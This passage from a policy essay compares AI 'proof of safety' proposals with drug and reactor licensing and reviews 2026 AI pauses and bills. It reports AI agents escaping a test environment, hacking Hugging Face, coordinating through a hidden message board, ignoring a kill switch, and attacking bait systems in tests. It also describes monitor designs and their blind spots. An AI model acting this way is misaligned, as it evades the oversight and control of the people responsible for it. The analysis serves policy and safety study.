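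In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined five decades of reactor cost data. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from what they called soft factors, such as supervising the workforce. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the researchers linked roughly a third of that increase to safety requirements. That is a large share, and it may understate their effect, since some supervision exists to satisfy inspectors. Still, on these figures, most of the increase came from poor productivity and management. According to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, South Korea brought its costs down by building the same few designs repeatedly under a stable set of rules.

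The clearest evidence that regulation was not the only obstacle is that utilities completed only two of the 14 large reactors the NRC licensed between 2012 and 2018. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing a 12,000-page application. One of Akash's readers had imagined a "proof" half that length as a barrier to small firms. The commission certified NuScale's design in January 2023, but the first project to use it was cancelled that November because the expected price of its electricity had risen too much.

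Developers could meet the rule at great expense, but almost nobody built a reactor. Nobody knows how many more they would have built if meeting the rule had cost less.

### The deaths from burning something else

Power companies that did not build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, and the smoke kills people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Peter Lang claimed in 2017 that reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if they had kept getting cheaper and spreading as fast as they did in the 1960s. That is an extreme upper bound, since few technologies keep their early pace for half a century.

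Studies of actual closures are more reliable. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after Fukushima led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that shutting Japan's reactors raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less, and the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered deaths from the accident.

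The break-even calculation is simple for reactors because the harm and the benefit can both be counted in lives. By a widely used estimate published in *The Lancet* in 2007, coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about three. A large reactor generates around eight terawatt-hours a year, so it saves about 200 lives a year if it replaces coal and 25 if it replaces gas. Suppose that a core-damage accident would kill 10,000 people, more than the 4,000 eventual deaths that a United Nations group projected among those most exposed at Chernobyl. At one accident in 10,000 years, the reactor would kill one person a year on average. It would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as accidents happened less than once in 400 years if it replaced gas, or less than once in 50 years if it replaced coal.

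Besides killing people, reactor accidents force others to leave their homes for years, and more than 2,000 people died from the strain of the Fukushima evacuation. Modern coal plants are also cleaner than older ones. But the gap in deaths between coal and nuclear power is wide enough to show that a regulator who counted only reactor accidents would have been guarding against the much smaller danger.

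### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

American politicians of both parties have accepted a version of this argument. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation, and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026.

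Former NRC chairs warned that the order threatened the agency's independence, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. Carpenter's findings about drugs are a reason to worry about the deadlines. But reviews had already begun to speed up without any change in the burden of proof. NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the expected 27. The applicant still has to show that the plant is safe, but the reformers changed how long the government may take to decide and whether it has to consider what is lost by refusing.

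### What AI regulators could borrow

Both industries offer some support for the irreversibility reply. Reactor licensing began about thirty years before the commission adopted a numerical goal, so regulators need not wait for an agreed limit for AI before asking developers for evidence. Both regimes make the developer pay for the research, but neither demands certainty, and a developer with good evidence can pass.

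Drug and reactor developers can win approval because they can fail safely first. A drug company can learn that a compound is poisonous from a trial with six volunteers, and an engineer can learn about meltdowns from a small reactor in a desert. Some AI systems can be tested this way too. They include the models Ball thought a law could reasonably target, those that help with a biological weapon, since testers can stop the attempt at any step. The method doesn't work for a system that might escape its testers, because the trial itself could cause the disaster. A law that demanded trial evidence for such a system would require developers to do the dangerous thing in order to get permission. They would have to rely instead on theory, weaker models, or containment they could prove in advance, and an "FDA for AI" modelled on drug trials has no phase for that kind of evidence.

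Critics can fairly reply that even an achievable standard can reduce what gets built. Such standards cut the flow of new drugs by half or nearly half and contributed to a pause of more than thirty years in new American reactors. The effect on AI might be smaller, since $500 million for an application would ruin most start-ups but not a company that already spends billions on training. But that cost would then also shield the largest companies from competition, which is close to the concentration of power that Ball fears.

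Regulators have their own reasons to lean towards refusal. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market, but officials who approve a good drug a year early get no such recognition, because the people it saves never learn that they were in danger. A legislature copying these regimes for AI could correct for this bias by requiring the agency to publish an estimate of the benefits lost with each refusal. For ordinary AI products, the estimated loss would often be large and sometimes decisive. It would matter less for a system that could do harm on the scale Tegmark fears.

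## Halts and bills for AI in 2026

The law makes drug companies and reactor builders wait for approval, but no American federal law did the same to AI developers in 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, still held back some of their work, citing safety. Politicians, advocates and Anthropic itself drafted laws that would give the government some or all of the power to decide what is held back.

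### Why OpenAI stopped some of its training

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said there were over 1,000 agents and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

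OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a broader halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

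The other reason for the halt was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

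OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, but it had already applied its strictest security rules for more than three weeks because the model might be that dangerous. Doubt about the evidence therefore counted against continuing, as it does under a requirement to prove safety, although OpenAI had imposed the rule on itself.

Forlini described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

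### What OpenAI wanted to see before restarting

On 18 August OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest run. Alignment means getting a system to behave as its makers intend. The company restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment.

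These explanations differ because evidence of alignment is about what the model would choose to do, while secure surroundings limit what it could do if it chose badly. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI first described something close to a trustworthiness argument, then restarted on what reads more like a control argument. It published no pass mark for either, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence of alignment had become good enough or whether better containment had made it seem less necessary.

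In its case for releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's training. OpenAI added automatic filters and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. If the filters caught 99% of what the model let through, about one request in 1,200 would succeed. Like the calculation about a reactor's two diesel generators, this one assumes that the failures are independent, but a trick that fools the model may also fool the filters.

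Another test was based directly on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running and planted bait nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, took the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, provided that Astra did not recognise the simulation. But the test covers the kind of accident that had already happened, and a more capable model might fail in a way nobody has seen.

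OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September. Its framework states this standard in words, whereas Wasil and colleagues would use a number, and no outside body had to agree with OpenAI's conclusion.

A smaller rule that OpenAI adopted in August is a much clearer case of putting the burden of proof on the developer. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

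This rule is strict but stops short of a ban, because interrupting one run does little harm and the staff have the records that could settle the question. It resembles the division Judge Weeramantry proposed for nuclear tests, since the detectors must find some sign of danger before anyone has to disprove it. The rule is therefore weakest against dangers the detectors miss. Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Forlini pointed to research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's motives accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make a model less likely to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

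The July attack happened during research work, so a law that required proof of safety only before public release would not have applied to it. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Those safeguards did not cover the research, and the company had not been monitoring all such work.

The attack also tests Ball's preferred method of building, learning and correcting. OpenAI made a serious mistake, recovered from it and tightened its rules, as he would expect. But people can correct only what they notice, and OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had been cooperating for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that keeping a close watch on agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". The delay was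 tolerable because people could still stop these agents once they found them.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he published a sequel and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

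Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. Small-scale research continued, and the company said it would wait longer if the improvements were still inadequate in January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quoted Amodei as saying the delay was not a response to a security incident, or to any credible worry that one had occurred.

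The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In one of those experiments, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Researchers may still use it for safety and security work during the wait, which is meant to give people time to study the new model before it is used to help build the next one. Unlike OpenAI's halt, the wait ends on a fixed date whatever the researchers find, unless the company extends it.

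| Halt | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tool-using research work | The Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation, checked for each piece of work | Varied; much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models meant for release | The attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
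| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | More evidence of alignment, then new security requirements | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic's use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The end of training | None beyond the passage of time | 14 days |

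In every case the company itself judged whether it had met the condition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The blog also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors in its share prospectus. Anthropic kept releasing other models in the meantime.

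The prospectus makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, because a false statement in it can have legal consequences. But it doesn't help outsiders judge whether six weeks was long enough. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. They could in principle check the dates and the quality of the work. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the AI companies were so far giving such evaluators less access than promised.

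Under the break-even formula, a short delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the chance of disaster only slightly. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a safe system is worth 1 a year and the loss from a disaster would be 1,000. A six-week delay gives up about 0.12, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least about one in 9,000. The calculation leaves out the ground a company might lose to a less careful rival. Amodei has said that by holding back the Mythos model from February to June, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

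### Four proposals and who carries the burden

Four proposals published or reported between September and December 2026 range from a permanent ban to a rule that allows releases unless a judge intervenes.

Only one of the four was formally before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The House version is H.R. 10538 (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill remained in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

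The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December. The institute lists Hamza Chaudhry as the author and names no congressional sponsor or bill number, so it is an advocacy group's draft. Anthropic had shown lawmakers its own draft in October. Amodei's sequel of 30 November is an essay that sets out five principles for a future law.

| Proposal | Scope | Burden of proof | Default | Exit |
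|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None, because proof of safety would make no difference | Prohibited | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the pause | "Advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | Developer, once the department has rules | Waits | Rules and a review process, then approval |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use or deployment of dangerous systems | Developer, through independent testing | Waits | Testing; none for the most dangerous systems |
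| Anthropic's October draft | Release of powerful models | Government, before a federal judge | Goes ahead | Not needed unless the judge orders a halt |
| Amodei's November outline | Training, internal use and release by frontier companies | Shared between company and regulator | Goes ahead unless a regulator intervenes, with a fixed wait before a new model helps to build its successor | Adequate safeguards, or the end of the wait |

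### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill combines a pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Unlike the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the bill sets no condition for lifting the ban. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. In this respect the bill treats superintelligence as the law treats a privately owned nuclear weapon. The sponsors compare its penalty of up to 20 years in prison with those for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon.

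A permanent ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors have already changed their definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably fitted this definition. Astra came out on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

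By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they had narrowed their definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is still a lower bar than the usual definition, which requires a system to greatly outperform all humans. Ball's imagined system of 2030, which does mathematics, programming and legal reasoning better than any person, could easily be illegal under the bill.

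The definition also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whatever its general intelligence. Nobody can establish that capability by experiment, so a company with a borderline model would need some argument that the model lacks it. Even a permanent ban would therefore still raise the question of proof for borderline models.

The pause would apply to less powerful systems and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established rules and review procedures. Companies would then need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. Wilkins reported that the department's secretary could decide what counts as "advanced" and move the threshold as the technology changed. The department would have full access to companies' data centres. According to Tom's Guide, it could also order companies to disable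 a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

The pause would become a requirement to prove safety, but no developer could end it by producing evidence. The two American halts to pathogen research worked the same way, and both lasted far longer than officials had planned. A new department could take a long time to set up. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it was formed from 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists and write its first rules. If a president who opposed regulation left the department unstaffed, the industry would stay paused.

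Sanders defends the bill with the simplest form of the irreversibility reply. At its introduction, he said that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just slow down. The comparison assumes that everyone can see the danger. Ball would answer that nobody has shown him where it is, and the bill's sponsors do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

They also argue that AI companies have broken their promises. Sanders's office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and said that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour this. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had announced its two-week pause 16 days earlier. But nothing outside the company had required OpenAI to pause or publish its reasons, as a law would.

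Some of the bill's support came from inside the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. These are individual views, but people whose employers and careers would suffer under the bill have little to gain by exaggerating the case for it.

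The same newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). After Democrats won the November midterm elections, Wilkins reported growing support. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would agree, and Trump could still veto any bill.

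Amodei (2026) gives the main objections to a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one country, and the bill tries to address that worry by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Zvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, Amodei's objection is mostly about whether such a pause is achievable. Zvi also found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't.

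### Testing before use

The AI Threat Prevention Act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could, for instance, enable cyberattacks or help build chemical and biological weapons. It would ban the most dangerous systems. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it would also apply to systems a company uses only internally.

The draft sorts systems by danger, much as Tegmark's graded classes would. How strict it would be depends on the standard a system must meet. A duty to test puts the work on the developer, who could still release a system after an alarming result unless the law also made a good result a condition of release. Clymer and colleagues' ratings suggest that there may be no reliable test for the most capable systems, in which case the banned category would have to cover them.

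### Proof of imminent danger

Anthropic's October draft bill leaves the burden of proof on the government, as American drug law did in 1906. The government could block a release if it determined that a model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the loss of human control over the system.

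Under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them if the payment did not compromise their independence. An evaluator who found a danger of a kind specified in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then bring its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

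The test does not require an especially large harm, since 50 injuries are far fewer than the deaths in any scenario that Tegmark or Sanders describes. Showing that the harm is imminent is harder. An evaluator's report that nobody can tell whether a new model is safe would not stop its release under the draft, but it would under a requirement to prove safety. Frances Kelsey could not have met the draft's standard for thalidomide in 1961, because she had found gaps in the evidence but had no proof of danger.

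Requiring harm to be imminent also works badly when the harm is irreversible. If a system copies itself beyond its developer's control, the danger may become provable only when it is too late for a court order to help. The power to block applies only to releases, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

The draft still has a respectable purpose. Ball feared that officials would use a licensing system to protect jobs and established businesses, and requiring a judge to see evidence of a specific danger guards against that. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill would also make developers test their models and publish the findings, and called its contents "sensible policies". The company declined to tell The Business Times how lawmakers had received the bill.

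Two other bills from July 2026 share some of the draft's features. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would cover development as well as release, but the government would again have to identify the danger.

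The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, instead requires developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. This addresses the claim that nobody could undo a mistake. In the earlier option-value example, a builder who could switch off a bad system after losing 5 did better by building at once than by waiting. That benefit depends on the switch working, and Tom's Hardware described an OpenAI agent that did not respond to its "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it by hand. A legislature that relied on kill switches in place of proof of safety would need developers to prove that the switches work.

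### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November outline would give regulators considerably more power than his company's October draft. Mynavi News and Diario TI describe the same five elements, which would bind only the companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments** at the start of training and of internal use, as well as before release, with public reports of serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits** by a government agency or a licensed outside body. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
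- **Embedded evaluators** with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- **A waiting period** of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, except in safety work. An agency could extend it.
- **Safety standards tied to capability**, under which regulators could stop a model that passed a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

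Under the last element, a regulator would have to show only that the model is very capable and that its safeguards fall short of the standard, which it can do without predicting anything. The October draft instead requires the government to show that a disaster is close. The company would then have to improve the safeguards before continuing. For models above the threshold, this comes close to requiring proof of safety, even though Amodei rejects a pause. He gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to an expert agency.

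The waiting period is his answer to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow and a large effect if it becomes very fast. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. Tegmark had worried that a month of machine research could produce more progress than humanity had made in a thousand years. A required wait would at least give people a role between one such step and the next.

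Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thought the waits were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams. His view has some support, because the waits would allow four generations a year, which is quick, and each might be a much bigger improvement than the last. Amodei's limit, like the cap on growth that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, doesn't depend on the company's evidence, but it regulates only the time between steps, while their cap adjusts the size of each step.

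Amodei argues that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and that careful builders can make the risks very small. He is right that the probability depends on what people do, but somebody must still estimate the remaining risk when a company wants to proceed. Zvi complained that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that this risk can be made acceptable. Zvi supported all the proposals on assessment and testing, but asked who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He expected that any company that wanted to get round the requirement would find a way.

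Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had supported was the October draft, which would override some state AI laws and do little of what Amodei now recommended. Amodei argues in the essay that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and he promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

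Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, objected to judging models one at a time. They argued that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official approval. Critics who call the proof requirement a ban start from the same premise, but they expect regulators to refuse everyone, while Westover and Sheffield expect regulators to approve models on weak evidence. The outcome would depend on what the law required regulators to do when tests were inconclusive. Amodei's outline would allow them to stop a model in that situation, while a safety proof requirement would oblige them to.

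## Whether the reply concedes the charge or rebuts it

Supporters of requiring proof of safety answer differently when critics call the requirement a ban. Some accept the word and defend the ban. Others say that a conditional rule is not a ban. A third group admits that the rule would ban one class of AI system for now, but argues that this class is dangerous enough to justify it.

### Who gives which answer

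Miotti (2025) comes close to conceding the charge outright in *Taking control*, a set of proposals for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Miotti wants companies to show regulators that the risk of extinction is acceptably low before they develop powerful systems. A company might show, for example, that its model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that tricking the model into misbehaving would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety" and calls this concerning, but still keeps the requirement.

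The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further. He argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that they should settle whether they can before trying to build one. He suspects they can't, in which case no company would ever meet the requirement. Tegmark made a milder concession when he told Ball that a 20-year wait for superintelligence would be "just fine".

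Akash gave the rebuttal on the forum in 2023, Stuart Russell gave it again when he defended the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Tegmark has used it too. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, the regulator Tegmark describes tells a company with an unconvincing case to "come back when you can". He also complained that people in Washington see a choice between more AI and less, when companies could go full speed on tools that people can control.

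The partial concession appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) grant that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but make an exception for superintelligence. They also acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian government. Tegmark's remarks, taken together, fit this position best.

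### Being a ban and being unjustified

The charge that the proof requirement amounts to a ban rests on the factual claim that no developer can now meet it, so frontier work would stop. It also includes the judgement that stopping this work would be wrong, and the irreversibility reply answers only that judgement.

Whether a rule is a ban and whether it is unjustified are separate questions. The American law against private nuclear weapons is a ban, and hardly anyone objects to it. A licensing scheme that every large company could pass, but that existed mainly to keep small ones out, would be unjustified without being a ban. So whether or not the proof requirement is a ban, its critics still have to show what is wrong with it, and its supporters still have to give a reason to adopt it.

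The dispute is partly about whether requiring proof of safety counts as a ban. The law forbids driving without a licence, but nobody calls this a ban on driving, because most adults can pass the test. If no living person could pass, people would call it a ban whatever the statute said. The strength of the rebuttal therefore depends on how likely it is that some developer will prove its AI safe within a reasonable time.

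Conceding the point weakens one of Tegmark's favourite arguments. He said that AI should face rules like those for medicines and restaurants, and those comparisons persuade people because drug companies and restaurants regularly pass. If nobody can pass, the comparisons still support making the company produce the evidence, but they don't support a 20-year halt.

Critics have a similar difficulty. No proof of safety is known, and critics conclude from this that the rule is unworkable, while supporters conclude that the work is reckless, but neither conclusion follows from that fact alone.

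### How long a halt could be worth

Supporters who concede the halt have to say how long it may last. The break-even formula gives an answer when we solve it for the length of the delay. With *L*, the loss from a disaster, measured in years of the benefits a safe system would bring, a halt is worthwhile if it lasts fewer years than

*pL* / (1 − *p*)

With the illustrative loss of 1,000, a halt is worthwhile for up to about 111 years if the probability of disaster, *p*, is 10%, the chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. The limit falls to ten years at 1% and to about five weeks at Ball's improvised 0.01%. These limits assume that the halt removes the danger entirely. If research during the halt only halves the danger, they are about half as long.

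Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that permits a pause of decades. Barnett and Scher (2025) contemplate a halt of "years, decades, or centuries" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda. On these numbers, a halt of several centuries would be too long at a 10% risk but worthwhile at 50%, and Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon.

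### Four questions for telling a condition from a ban

Since the word "ban" settles so little, it helps to ask four more specific questions about any proposed rule.

1. Could anybody, in principle, produce the proof?
2. May people continue the research that could produce it?
3. Does the rule cover only the dangerous class of systems?
4. Who can lift the rule, and on what evidence?

A condition that nobody could ever meet amounts to a permanent ban. New Zealand's demand that French nuclear tests cause no contamination at all was such a condition, according to its own evidence. So was Greg Colbourn's demand for zero failure modes. A limit on probability is different because a developer might one day get below it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that a treaty might require.

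One possible standard is mathematical proof. In 2023, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that researchers extract the algorithms a network has learned and attach a computer-checkable proof that those algorithms meet a safety requirement. Many people in the industry consider this hopeless. Another standard is a complete inventory of the concepts a model uses, with a demonstration that they account for its output. Researchers have not agreed on how to tell when such an inventory is complete.

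The remaining kind of evidence is a contest, which a company could run today. Finke describes one in which well-paid testers had a fixed time to make a model produce harmful output in ten test cases. They spent about 3,000 hours, and many succeeded in some cases, but none succeeded in all ten. An open version of the challenge then let anyone try, and several people broke all ten within five days. A developer can pass this sort of test, but passing it proves much less than the other two kinds of evidence would.

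The second question, about research, is harder for a treaty than for a domestic licence. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After a little over four years at that rate, a run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began.

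Their argument is sound if the aim is to stop progress altogether, but it could make the halt harder to lift. Scher and colleagues say that one condition for lifting it might be a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research. Some alignment findings about how models work would also help people build stronger ones, and inspectors would have to decide which projects to allow. The treaty's drafters call research bans "normally a bad idea" and want this one to be as narrow as possible.

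The treaty's narrow scope is the best part of the rebuttal, but supporters can overstate how narrow it is. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anybody could download in 2025, took roughly four to five times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow. The treaty would therefore forbid training new models at a scale that companies had already reached without disaster. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford.

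The drafters set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. That is a reasonable motive, but it means the partial concession covers far more than superintelligence. A supporter who says the rule leaves other AI alone should say where the line is, because the treaty also stops ordinary systems that fall well short of the superintelligence the drafters fear.

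A prohibition is conditional if particular evidence would oblige officials to lift it, or at least to give reasons for refusing. It isn't enough that somebody has the power to lift it, because any legislature can repeal its own ban. Even a treaty without an exit clause can end if every party agrees, as Finke notes, citing the international convention on treaties.

| Proposal | Could anyone produce the proof? | May the research continue? | What stays legal? | Who lifts the rule, and on what evidence? |
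|---|---|---|---|---|
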